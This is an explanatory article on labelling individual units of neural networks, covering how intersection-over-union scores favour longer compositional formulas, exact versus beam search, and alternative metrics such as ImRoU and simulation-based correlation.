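# Accuracy and usefulness of neuron explanations: why a higher overlap score can come with a harder-to-read label

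## Neuron labels and how overlap is scored

A neuron explanation, or label, is a short description of the inputs that activate one element of a neural network. The element acquires its behaviour in training, and researchers then look for words that match it. They commonly grade a label by intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the places where the label applies coincide with the places where the element is active. A label may be a single concept such as "water", or a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, and longer formulas tend to score higher.

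A label with a higher score may still be less helpful to a reader. In *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, a chapter in the proceedings *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Harth (2022) distinguished a label's accuracy, as measured by IoU, from how much it helps a person understand. He wrote that a formula of ten concepts "may still be less useful than one of length 3", even though its IoU is higher. He did not test this by giving people short and long formulas to work with, and the two annotators in the chapter's small study did not see the formulas. He also did not test his claim, in the same passage, that the new connectors he proposed were intuitively simple and so would help understanding.

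### Units, concepts and the threshold

A unit is one element of a network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In a convolutional network, which is designed to process images, each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Much of the work on labels uses a version of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 7 by 7 grid of activations for every image.

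To find out what a unit responds to, researchers need a probing dataset, a collection of images in which somebody has already marked what is where. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built one called Broden from five existing image collections and tested units against 1,197 concepts in it. The concepts include colours, textures, objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most of the marks are precise to the pixel, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A scene or texture label applies to the whole image. The locations where a label applies form its label mask.

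A concept is either present at a location or absent, while an activation can take any value, so the two need a common form before anyone can compare them. Bau and colleagues turn the activation into a yes or no. For each unit they pool its activations over every location of every image and set a threshold T such that only 0.5% of the values lie above it:

P(activation > T) = 0.005

The locations above T make up the neuron mask. A unit's grid is much coarser than the concept marks, so Bau and colleagues first enlarge it by interpolation to the resolution of the marks. Harth instead shrank the marks to 7 by 7 cells, partly because his connectors would otherwise have taken too much computation. His scores are therefore hard to compare directly with earlier ones.

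The threshold is set relative to each unit's own activations, so every unit's mask covers about one location in 200, however strong or weak those activations are. On a 7-by-7 grid, this is an average of one active cell for every four images. Because active cells cluster, about 95% of images in Harth's data contained none.

A label found this way describes only a unit's strongest responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) call such labels incomplete for this reason. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that a single unit can have several roles that looking only at its highest activations would miss.

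### Intersection over union

Write N for the neuron mask and L for the label mask. The score is

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

where the bars count locations. The numerator is the number of locations that lie in both masks, the denominator the number that lie in at least one. The score is 0 when the masks never meet and 1 when they are identical.

In a toy probing dataset of two images with 16 locations each, a unit is active at 5 of the 32 locations (a far larger share than 0.5%, to keep the numbers small). The concept "water" applies at 6 locations, and the unit is active at 3 of these. The union then has 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 locations, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. The 2 active locations without water and the 3 water locations where the unit is inactive are both errors that lower the IoU. The 24 locations with neither water nor activity do not enter the calculation.

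The counts are totalled over the whole dataset before the division, so a photograph filled by a lake affects the score more than one with a puddle in the corner. However, Bau and colleagues leave out images that have no mark in the concept's category, because some of the source collections lack some types of mark. A colour concept, for instance, is scored only on images with colour marks.

Scores on real units are much lower than in the toy example. If the neuron mask and the label mask are equally large, an IoU of 0.16 means they share about 28% of their locations.

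### One concept per unit

Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection on this score. For each unit, the procedure computes the IoU of the unit's mask with every concept in Broden and uses the concept with the highest IoU as the label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. The cutoff is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in each network but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

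Bau and colleagues wanted to rank networks by how many distinct human concepts their units match, and they defined interpretability as this match. They also checked that it makes sense to label single units. In a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an older image network, they replaced the units with random mixtures of one another. The mixing was a rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts that the layer matched fell by 80%. The match with human concepts therefore depends on the particular units that training produces.

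With one concept per unit, all labels are about equally short. The score can improve only by changing the word, not by adding more words, so the trade-off that Harth described cannot arise. But the label can be badly incomplete, because a unit may pass the cutoff for several concepts and Network Dissection reports only the top-ranked one. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image network, was active on both horses and dogs. A concept that is missing from Broden cannot become a label, however well it would fit.

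### Building formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, set out to relax the limit of one concept per label. They argued that a unit may respond reliably to dogs without being specialised for dogs. Other researchers had already described polysemantic units, which activate for several unrelated concepts, so a single word cannot describe them.

Another drawback of single-concept labels is that many units share the same one. When Mu and Andreas gave each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 its best single concept, the units got only about 200 different labels between them. Fifteen units were labelled "pool table" and twelve "house". Only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit, compared with 97% when the labels were formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas read this as a sign that the units are more specialised than Network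 Dissection suggests. Some of the increase is inevitable, though, because there are vastly more formulas than concepts and two units with slightly different masks will seldom get the same formula.

The number of formulas also makes the search hard. The part of Broden that Mu and Andreas used has 1,105 concepts. With three connectors, there are some 12 billion ways to write down three concepts in a row, and each additional concept multiplies the figure by more than 3,000. They therefore used beam search, a procedure that follows up only the most promising candidates:

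1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the neuron mask and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the dataset, by AND, OR or AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score these and keep the best ten again.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, and return the one with the highest IoU.

OR adds locations to the label mask, while AND and AND NOT remove them. Suppose that in the toy example "river" applies at two locations that "water" does not cover, and that the unit is active at one of them. The label "water OR river" then covers 8 locations and shares 4 with the neuron mask. The union has 5 + 8 − 4 = 9 locations, so the IoU rises from 0.375 to 4/9, or about 0.44. Suppose also that two of the 8 locations are blue and that the unit is inactive at both. Adding "AND NOT blue" removes them, so the label covers 6 locations and still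 shares 4 with the neuron mask. The union shrinks to 7, and the IoU rises to 4/7, or about 0.57.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a concept that scores poorly early on before combining it with another that would have made it useful. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes a search that does find the best formula. According to its slides, 9% of earlier formulas for a ResNet and 39% for a DenseNet fall short of the optimum, with two other networks in between.

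Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units with labels of up to ten concepts, and judged 31% of them polysemantic. One such unit has the three-concept label "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". They saw a meaningful combination of concepts in the other 88 units. For 50 of these, the words in the label are related, as in "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". For 28, only the images are related. The unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no concept. The last 10 units respond to a narrower version of a known concept. Mu and Andreas made these judgements by eye, and a reader who had only the label for the vertical-rail unit might well have judged it polysemantic.

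### Unit 483

One of the ten narrower units is number 483, which Mu and Andreas use to illustrate the search. These are the scores they give for its candidate labels:

| Label | Concepts | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 0.14 |
| river | 1 | 0.08 |
| blue | 1 | 0.006 |
| NOT blue | 1 | 0.004 |
| water OR river | 2 | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 3 | 0.16 |

Network Dissection would stop at "water". The search adds "river", which picks up active locations that the annotators had marked as river but not as water, and this raises the score by 0.01. It then excludes blue locations, which adds another 0.01. "NOT blue" is almost useless as a label by itself because it holds nearly everywhere in the dataset, so a mask that covers 0.5% of the locations can score little more than 0.005 against it. Combined with "water OR river", it helps by excluding locations where there is water but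 the unit is inactive.

A difference of 0.01 is small. Another illustration in the same paper gives a score of 0.13 for the same unit and formula, so the two scores for this one formula differ by more than the scores of the best single concept and the finished formula. The order of the candidates is probably more reliable than the second decimal of their scores.

The formula is also easy to put into plain words, as "water that is not blue". Mu and Andreas used a label of this kind to change a network's prediction. One of the units that contribute most to the prediction "swimming hole" activates for non-blue water. When they made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and it did so in several other networks trained on the same photographs. The label "water" would not have suggested that edit, so the extra concepts were useful here. However, Mu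 and Andreas had invented the method, and they did not compare themselves with anyone who worked from the shorter label.

In a second experiment, Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They counted every activation above zero as active, instead of only the top 0.5%. The search gave unit 473 a formula of five concepts, which requires a singular or plural noun in the first sentence and excludes the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. The formula's IoU is 0.586, more than three times that of the formula for unit 483, but Mu and Andreas marked the unit "unclear". Part of the higher IoU may come from the looser threshold, since a unit that is active on many sentence pairs will overlap with almost any label that covers most of them.

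## Why longer formulas score higher

The search for a label favours longer formulas. Allowing more concepts in a formula can never lower the best available IoU, and when the score is low, adding even a poorly matching concept can raise it.

### A higher limit cannot lower the best score

Let S(n) be the highest IoU that any formula of at most n concepts reaches for a given unit and probing dataset. Every formula of at most n concepts is also a formula of at most n + 1 concepts, so the maximum over the larger set is at least as high:

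S(1) ≤ S(2) ≤ S(3) ≤ …

This argument applies to any unit, even one with random activations. It would also hold if every formula had to contain exactly n concepts, as long as concepts could be repeated, because "water OR water" has the same label mask as "water".

However, allowing longer formulas does not always raise the score. When Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten concepts for unit 30 of ResNet-18, the search returned a formula with six.

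Beam search only approximates S(n), so its score can stay below S(n) at every length. But if it returns the best formula it has found at any length, its score also cannot fall as the length limit rises, because a higher limit only adds rounds to the same search.

### When one more concept helps

Write the IoU as I/U, where I is the size of the intersection and U that of the union. Suppose an OR term adds new locations to the label mask, and the unit is active at i of them (hits) and inactive at e (false positives). The hits were in the union already, because the unit is active there, so only the false positives enlarge it. The new score is (I + i)/(U + e), and cross-multiplying shows that it exceeds I/U exactly when

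i/e > I/U

An AND NOT term works in the opposite direction. If it removes r false positives and loses h hits, the new score is (I − h)/(U − r). The lost hits stay in the union, again because the unit is active there. The score rises exactly when

h/r < I/U

The same condition covers AND, which removes the part of the label mask that lies outside the new concept.

For example, suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and its label covers 1,000 pixels, with 112 pixels in common. The union has 1,888 pixels, so the IoU is 112/1,888, or 0.059. An OR term then adds 500 new pixels to the label, and the unit is active on only 40 of them. The label is wrong on 92% of the new pixels, but the score rises to 152/2,348, or 0.065. If the unit had been active on 28 of the new pixels instead of 40, the score would have stayed the same.

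The addition also makes the label less precise, as the share of its pixels that are hits falls from 11.2% to 10.1%. The IoU still rises because the label now covers 15.2% of the unit's active pixels, up from 11.2%.

Both conditions reduce to one rule about the share of hits among the pixels that a term adds or removes. The break-even share is

I/(I + U) = I/(|N| + |L|)

Adding pixels raises the score if their share of hits is above this value, and removing pixels raises it if their share is below. The value is 5.6% in the example, but it would be 9% at an IoU of 0.099 and 37% at 0.586. When the starting score is low, an OR term can therefore raise it even if most of the pixels it adds are misses, but an exclusion can raise it only if very few of the pixels it removes are hits. In the example, an AND NOT term that removes 100 false positives can remove at most five hits and still raise the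 score. This is consistent with La Rosa and colleagues' observation that the three-concept formulas returned by beam search mostly used OR connectors.

A concept chosen at random would not normally meet this low bar. With the usual threshold, a unit is active at 0.5% of all locations, so about 2 or 3 of 500 arbitrary pixels would be hits, far fewer than the 28 required. The added concept must match the unit much better than chance, though it can still match badly. However, the search covers more than a thousand concepts, and only one has to qualify.

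The rule favours the broadest label when a unit has nothing to do with any concept. Suppose the unit is active at a share p of all locations. Apart from chance fluctuations, every concept then has the same share of hits, p. The break-even share is p × |L|/(|N| + |L|), which is always less than p, so every OR term that widens the label raises the score. La Rosa and colleagues saw this when they ran their search on untrained networks, with the activations divided into several ranges. The search produced broad unions, typically of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

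Blindly widening a label can raise its IoU to at most p, the fraction of activations that count. Under the usual threshold, which keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, p is 0.005, too low to account for the scores of trained units. With wider activation ranges, p is larger, and a broad label can reach a respectable score without describing anything the unit has learned.

### Measured gains in two networks

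In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, Mu and Andreas found that mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. If the two masks were equally large, they would share about 18% of their locations instead of 11%. Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant and take it as evidence that formulas capture behaviour that single concepts miss. Raising the limit on formula length could not have lowered the score, so an increase alone would not support this conclusion, but this increase is too large for blind widening to explain.

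The gain varies greatly between units. Mu and Andreas list the first forty without selecting them, and these are five of the entries:

| Unit | Best single concept | IoU, one concept | IoU, up to three | IoU, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 16 | indoor ice rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
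| 30 | balcony interior | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

For most of the forty units, the first two extra concepts raise the score more than all the later ones together. The three-concept label for unit 0 is "reception OR work surface OR bar". The longer formula adds ticket counters and button panels and excludes desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers. Those seven concepts raise the score by 0.001.

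Unit 16 is an exception. Its three-concept label lists an ice rink, a basketball court and a martial arts gym. Adding seven more OR terms, including "windmill", "hangar" and "fire escape", raises the score from 0.064 to 0.112. Mu and Andreas judged this unit polysemantic, so a long list may be its only accurate label.

The mean score levels off after ten concepts. Mu and Andreas note that this agrees with an earlier finding that few units detect more than ten distinct concepts. The break-even rule suggests another reason. As the score rises, a new OR term needs a larger share of hits to raise it further, and by then the search has already used the concepts that contribute most. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Mu and Andreas also mention noisy activations and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons why so much behaviour remains unexplained.

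In the language network, scores were still rising beyond 30 concepts. The probing dataset has 10,000 sentence pairs, each counted as one location. Most of the concepts, more than 4,000, record whether a particular word or part of speech occurs in the first or second sentence. Many of the words probably occur in only a few pairs. A word that adds three active pairs and two inactive ones has i/e = 1.5, which is above any possible IoU, so it always raises the score. With thousands of words to try, the search is unlikely to run out of such additions soon. This would explain the continued rise, though Mu and Andreas did not investigate the cause.

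### A search that finds the best formula

Researchers did not know how far beam search falls short of the best available score until they could compute S(n) itself. Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin computed it for formulas of up to three concepts in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. At their assumed speed of five milliseconds per formula, checking all of the roughly 15 billion formulas that the full version of Broden allows would take more than two years for one unit.

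Their method avoids most of this work by calculating limits on the score of a formula without building its mask. They divide the locations in the dataset into unique elements, which have exactly one concept mark, and common elements, which have several. A white pixel on a dog is a common element if both "dog" and "white" apply to it. The hits and false positives of any label divide in the same way, so

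IoU = (I_u + I_c)/(|N| + E_u + E_c)

where I_u and I_c are the hits on unique and common elements, and E_u and E_c are the false positives. The score is unchanged, because the active locations plus the false positives make up the union.

The division helps because the effect of a connector on unique elements is simple:

- OR adds up the unique elements of the two sides, since they cannot overlap.
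- AND removes all unique elements, since no second concept applies to them.
- AND NOT keeps all the unique elements of the existing label.

The effect on common elements depends on how much the two masks overlap, which is slow to check, so La Rosa and Gilpin calculate a best and a worst case. In an example from their slides, "dog" and "white" each have two common hits, one common false positive and one unique false positive, and "white" also has one unique hit. The label "dog OR white" then has exactly one unique hit and two unique false positives. It also has two to four common hits and one or two common false positives, depending on how many the two concepts share. If the unit is active at six locations, the IoU is between 3/10 and 5/9.

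A further estimate covers every longer formula that could grow out of the current one. Its upper limit assumes that the remaining concepts help as much as the dataset could allow. With OR, for instance, this means taking the largest numbers of hits that any concepts have in each image and assuming that none of these hits coincide. No real combination can exceed this limit, though possibly none reaches it.

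The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower limit for everything that can grow out of each single concept.
2. Note the highest lower limit, and discard every branch whose upper limit falls below it.
3. Extend the most promising remaining branch, or compute its exact IoU if it is complete.
4. Update the limits, discard again, and repeat until no branch remains that could beat the best formula found.

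A discarded branch cannot contain the best formula, because the upper limit calculated for its IoU is never too low. On Broden, the search computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average. It took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as plain beam search with a width of five.

The method works only if formulas are short. La Rosa and Gilpin remark that if length were unlimited, the maximum score would converge to 1 and the estimate would be useless. Every branch would seem able to reach a near-perfect score, so the search could not discard any. They add that formulas are short in practice because long ones would not help users, but they did not test this with users.

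Unlimited formula length brings the IoU to 1 only if the concept marks separate every active location from every inactive one. If two pixels have exactly the same marks and the unit is active at only one of them, every formula includes both or neither, so the maximum IoU is below 1. That maximum depends partly on how finely the annotators marked the images.

### How far beam search falls short

La Rosa and Gilpin compared their formulas with those from a beam search of width five, again with at most three concepts. They sort the differences into three categories. In the first, the two formulas use different concepts and have different scores. In the second, they use the same concepts but connect them differently, which changes the score. In the third, the concepts and the score are the same and only the connections differ. The slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, to the three in the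 paper:

| Network | Formulas that differ from the optimal one | Different concepts | Same concepts, different IoU | Same concepts, same IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |

The last three columns divide up the formulas that differ. La Rosa and Gilpin count all of these as non-optimal, including those with the same IoU as the optimal formula. Counting only formulas with a lower IoU gives about 7% for ResNet-18, 23% for AlexNet, 24% for EfficientViT and 28% for DenseNet-161.

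Beam search usually scores only slightly lower than the optimal search. Among the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagree, the mean IoU is 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. For DenseNet-161, the means are 0.039 and 0.041, close to Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04 for detectors. La Rosa and Gilpin call it debatable whether optimality matters for units below that cutoff. These results don't show how much beam search misses in formulas of ten concepts, where it has many more chances to drop a useful candidate.

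The difference can be larger for single units. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, beam search returns "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.0875. The optimal formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", scores 0.1001, which is also higher than the 0.089 that Mu and Andreas reached for the same unit with up to ten concepts. Here, a better choice of three concepts raised the score more than the extra length did. To find the optimal formula, beam search would have had to keep "table" or "dining room" in one round and their combination in the next.

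In the second category, the order of the connectors matters. "(table OR sink) AND white" scores 0.036, while "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040. Both formulas cover white tables and white sinks, but the second also covers sinks of other colours.

An example of the third category is "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", for which the optimal search returns "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Ball pits and dining rooms never occur together in the dataset, so the two formulas cover the same pixels and have the same IoU. But a reader of the first might conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which cannot be confirmed from the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the label unverified and reasonably prefer the second formula because it avoids the claim.

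La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the optimal formulas are as easy to interpret as the earlier ones because they have the same structure and maximum length, but they did not test this with readers. Some optimal formulas would read almost the same as the earlier ones. For unit 45, the optimal search replaces "manufactured home" with "outdoor garage" as the excluded concept in a label for houses and roofs, which raises the score by 0.0001. Others differ in form. For unit 30, a plain list of three places becomes a formula with both AND and OR. La Rosa and Gilpin leave it to future research whether precision and ease of understanding conflict at all.

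## What a higher overlap score shows about accuracy

A label is accurate if it predicts both where a unit is active and where it is not. IoU combines the two in one number, so a rise in IoU can come from better predictions or from the way the score is calculated. A label can also improve a lot and still be wrong most of the time.

### How often a label is wrong

Precision is the share of a label's locations at which the unit is active, and recall is the share of the unit's active locations that the label covers. If the neuron mask and the label mask both have n locations and share I of them, precision and recall both equal I/n, and the union has 2n − I locations. An IoU of 0.1 then means

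I/(2n − I) = 0.1
1.1 × I = 0.2 × n
I/n ≈ 0.18

About 82% of the label's positive predictions are therefore wrong, and the label misses 82% of the active locations. Harth made the same calculation and called the accuracy of his own formulas poor. The gain that Mu and Andreas found in ResNet-18 looks modest by this measure, since the share of positive predictions that are wrong falls only from 89% to 82%.

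A label with a precision of 18% is still 36 times as precise as a random label would be, because the usual threshold makes a unit active at 0.5% of all locations.

Low scores also look worse than they are when the active regions are small. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that a difference of even one pixel has a large effect on small structures. In Harth's data, more than half of the images with any activity had only one to three active cells out of 49. If a unit is active at two neighbouring cells and the label covers the same pair shifted by one cell, they share one cell out of three and the IoU is 0.33. If the shift is two cells, the IoU is 0, the same as for a label that covers cells in the wrong photograph. Harth noted that the score doesn't account for distance, but found that measuring distance would take too much computation. He did not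 report how many errors were near misses.

### Labels for whole scenes

A scene concept such as "bathroom" covers either all 49 cells of an image or none. When Harth searched for three-concept formulas with the highest IoU, 892 of the 1,536 concepts (58%) in the 512 formulas were scene concepts. Units whose formulas had three scene concepts were active on small parts of an image, much like units whose formulas had none, so the high share of scene concepts doesn't show that many units respond to scenes as a whole.

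Scene concepts can still enter a formula under the break-even rule. At an IoU of 0.059, adding an OR term raises the score if the unit is active at more than 5.6% of the locations the term adds, or 2.7 of a photograph's 49 cells. Adding a scene whose photographs average three active cells therefore raises the score, even though the label is wrong about the other 46.

Harth proposed a corrected score, ImRoU (intersection minus random intersection over union). For each image, he estimated how many hits the label would get if its cells were scattered over that image at random, and subtracted a fraction r of this number:

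ImRoU = Σ (|N ∩ L ∩ G| − r × |N ∩ G| × |L ∩ G| / |G|) / |N ∪ L|

The sum runs over all images G, where |G| is the number of cells in an image. Harth then divided the result by the highest value any label could reach for the unit, so a perfect label scores 1.

In his example, a unit is active at 14 of an image's 49 cells and the label covers 21, with 7 cells in common. Random placement would give an overlap of 14 × 21/49 = 6 cells on average, so the overlap within the image is barely above chance. With r = 0.75, the image adds 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 to the numerator, compared with 7 under IoU.

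A scene label for the same image covers all 49 cells and so has 14 hits, exactly the number expected at random. It contributes 14 − 0.75 × 14 = 3.5. If this image were the whole dataset, the scores would be:

| Label | Cells covered | Hits | IoU | ImRoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image | 21 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Whole scene | 49 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

IoU ranks the scene label first and ImRoU ranks it second. With r = 1, every scene label would score 0 regardless of how the unit activated. Harth considered this undesirable and chose r = 0.75, but he described the choice as non-trivial and gave no test for choosing this value over others.

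When Harth repeated the search with ImRoU in place of IoU, scene concepts fell from 58% to 14% of all concepts, and the number of formulas without any scene concept rose from 52 to 331. The units, dataset, connectors and formula length stayed the same, which means the choice of score accounted for much of the prevalence of scenes in the first set of formulas. However, Harth justified the correction mainly by intuition, and a higher ImRoU does not prove that a label is better either.

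### Lower activations and default labels

Both scores depend on the threshold, which usually keeps only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes the labels. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, therefore covers the lower activations too. It uses K-means clustering to divide a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searches for a separate three-concept formula for each.

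A unit's labels can differ considerably between activation ranges. Unit 455 of ResNet-18 responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Unit 368 has labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. Both figures are subjective, but they suggest that a label for the top range is often a poor guide to how a unit behaves in other ranges.

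In the lowest ranges, the search often settles on the same broad unions, mostly of colours, that it returns for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels, and a few of them recur across many units. The results for ResNet-18 show how little a high IoU can mean:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Ranges with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
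| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative labels have the highest scores, probably because the lowest range of activations covers a large share of all locations, which favours broad labels. In a DenseNet whose activations can be negative, values near zero fall in the middle range, and the search gave 95% of units a default label for that range. IoU scores are therefore comparable only between labels for the same range of activations.

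La Rosa and colleagues also warn that a longer formula can raise IoU artificially, and they recommend looking at several measures together. They compared the best single concepts with three-concept formulas from beam search, both for the top 0.5% of activations:

| Measure | Meaning | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Overlap of the two masks | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Detection accuracy | Precision, as defined above | 0.15 | 0.18 |
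| Activation coverage | Recall, as defined above | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Explanation coverage | Share of images with activity in which the label overlaps it | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sample coverage | Share of images with the label in which the unit is active on it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Label masking | Similarity of the unit's activations when only the labelled region is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

IoU rises by more than half with longer labels, while the other measures barely change or get slightly worse. La Rosa and colleagues call the longer labels only slightly better and attribute the higher IoU to the labels' length.

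That may be a little harsh, because averages of precision and recall can hide a real improvement. A narrow label with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.03 has an IoU of 0.03, while a label with 0.165 for both has the same average but an IoU of 0.09. Longer formulas may help by bringing precision and recall closer together. This is consistent with the standard deviations, which show that both vary less between units with three concepts than with one. The drop in label masking is also hard to interpret, because most of the single-concept labels are scenes. A scene label leaves the whole photograph visible, so masking changes nothing in images that have the label.

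IoU can rise while precision falls. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares labels drawn from a closed set of concepts with labels drawn from an open vocabulary. In the first activation range of one network, the open vocabulary raised mean IoU from 0.193 to 0.269, but detection accuracy, which measures precision, fell from 0.385 to 0.369. The gain in IoU came from activation coverage, which rose from 0.280 to 0.499, and not from fewer false predictions. The fall in precision is small compared with the variation in the data.

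### Sanity checks for the score

Despite these problems, IoU does better than most of the alternatives. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that researchers have used or could use to grade labels. They reasoned that a correct label should score higher than one that is too specific or too general.

They illustrate this with a dataset of six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary unit that is active only on pets.

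| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU singles out "pet".

Two tests generalise the example:

- **Missing Labels Test.** Remove half of a concept's marks at random, which makes the concept too specific.
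- **Extra Labels Test.** Add marks to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too general.

A score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, with real units from vision and language models and with simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

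Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). IoU fell for 93.6% of the real units when marks were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra marks. Recall never fell in the Extra Labels Test, yet many earlier studies in effect measured only recall, because they asked people only whether a label fits the images that most activate a unit. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, failed both tests. For a rare concept, most inputs have neither the label nor any activity, so accuracy barely changes when the label gets worse.

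Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. The tests also have little bearing on the way in which a search lengthens a formula. They start from the best or correct concept for a unit, and the Extra Labels Test adds marks at random. Random marks raise IoU only if

b/d > I/U

where b counts the active locations that the label misses and d the inactive ones that it leaves unmarked. With the usual threshold, b/d is at most about 0.005, so random additions will lower nearly any realistic score. A search instead picks concepts that clear the break-even share, even if most of the locations they add are misses.

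The same paper gives a reason to expect real gains from longer labels. Oikarinen and colleagues count a combination such as "water OR river" as a single concept. For a polysemantic unit, a label that names only one of its concepts is too specific, and a score that passes the Missing Labels Test should favour a label that names more of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose correct label they knew, mostly output units that stand for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81. Precision reached 0.80, almost as high as IoU, even though it had failed a sanity check. F1 tied with IoU because F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always give the same ranking. The researchers suggest that IoU loses information when it reduces activations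 to yes or no, and that no single threshold suits every unit. They caution that hidden units may behave differently from the output units they tested.

### Scores on the data used for the search

Oikarinen and colleagues also advise researchers to score a label on data that wasn't used to choose it. A search picks the label with the highest IoU on the probing dataset, and some of that score may be due to chance. Allowing longer formulas adds more candidates, which makes a lucky match more likely.

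Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on the gap between the measured IoU and the IoU on the underlying distribution of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every candidate is at most

√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2U))

where |C| is the number of candidate labels and U the number of inputs in the union. They did not apply the formula to labels of different lengths, but the calculation is simple. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs in the union, the limit is 0.023 for the 1,105 single concepts that Mu and Andreas used. It is 0.037 for the 12 billion formulas of three concepts, and 0.065 for formulas of ten. These values are about as large as the gains in IoU from longer formulas.

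The actual gap is probably much smaller, because the limit treats all candidates as unrelated, whereas most formulas differ only slightly from many others. However, the limit also assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Scoring the formulas on new images would be a more direct check.

### Longer labels under another score

Raising the limit on explanation length cannot lower the best value of the score the search maximises, so a useful test needs a different score. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide such a test for two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They remark that a more complex explanation is typically more accurate but harder to understand. They did not test whether complex explanations are harder to understand, but their automated scores are relevant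 to whether they are more accurate.

The scores come from simulation, which predicts a unit's activations from its label alone. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates the probability that each concept is present in an image. Oikarinen and colleagues then combine the probabilities according to the label's formula. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, AND gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and OR gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The final score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over 10,000 images. It uses the full range of activations, without a threshold.

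| Method | Concepts per label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Compositional formulas | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Clustered formulas | 5 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Clustered formulas | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
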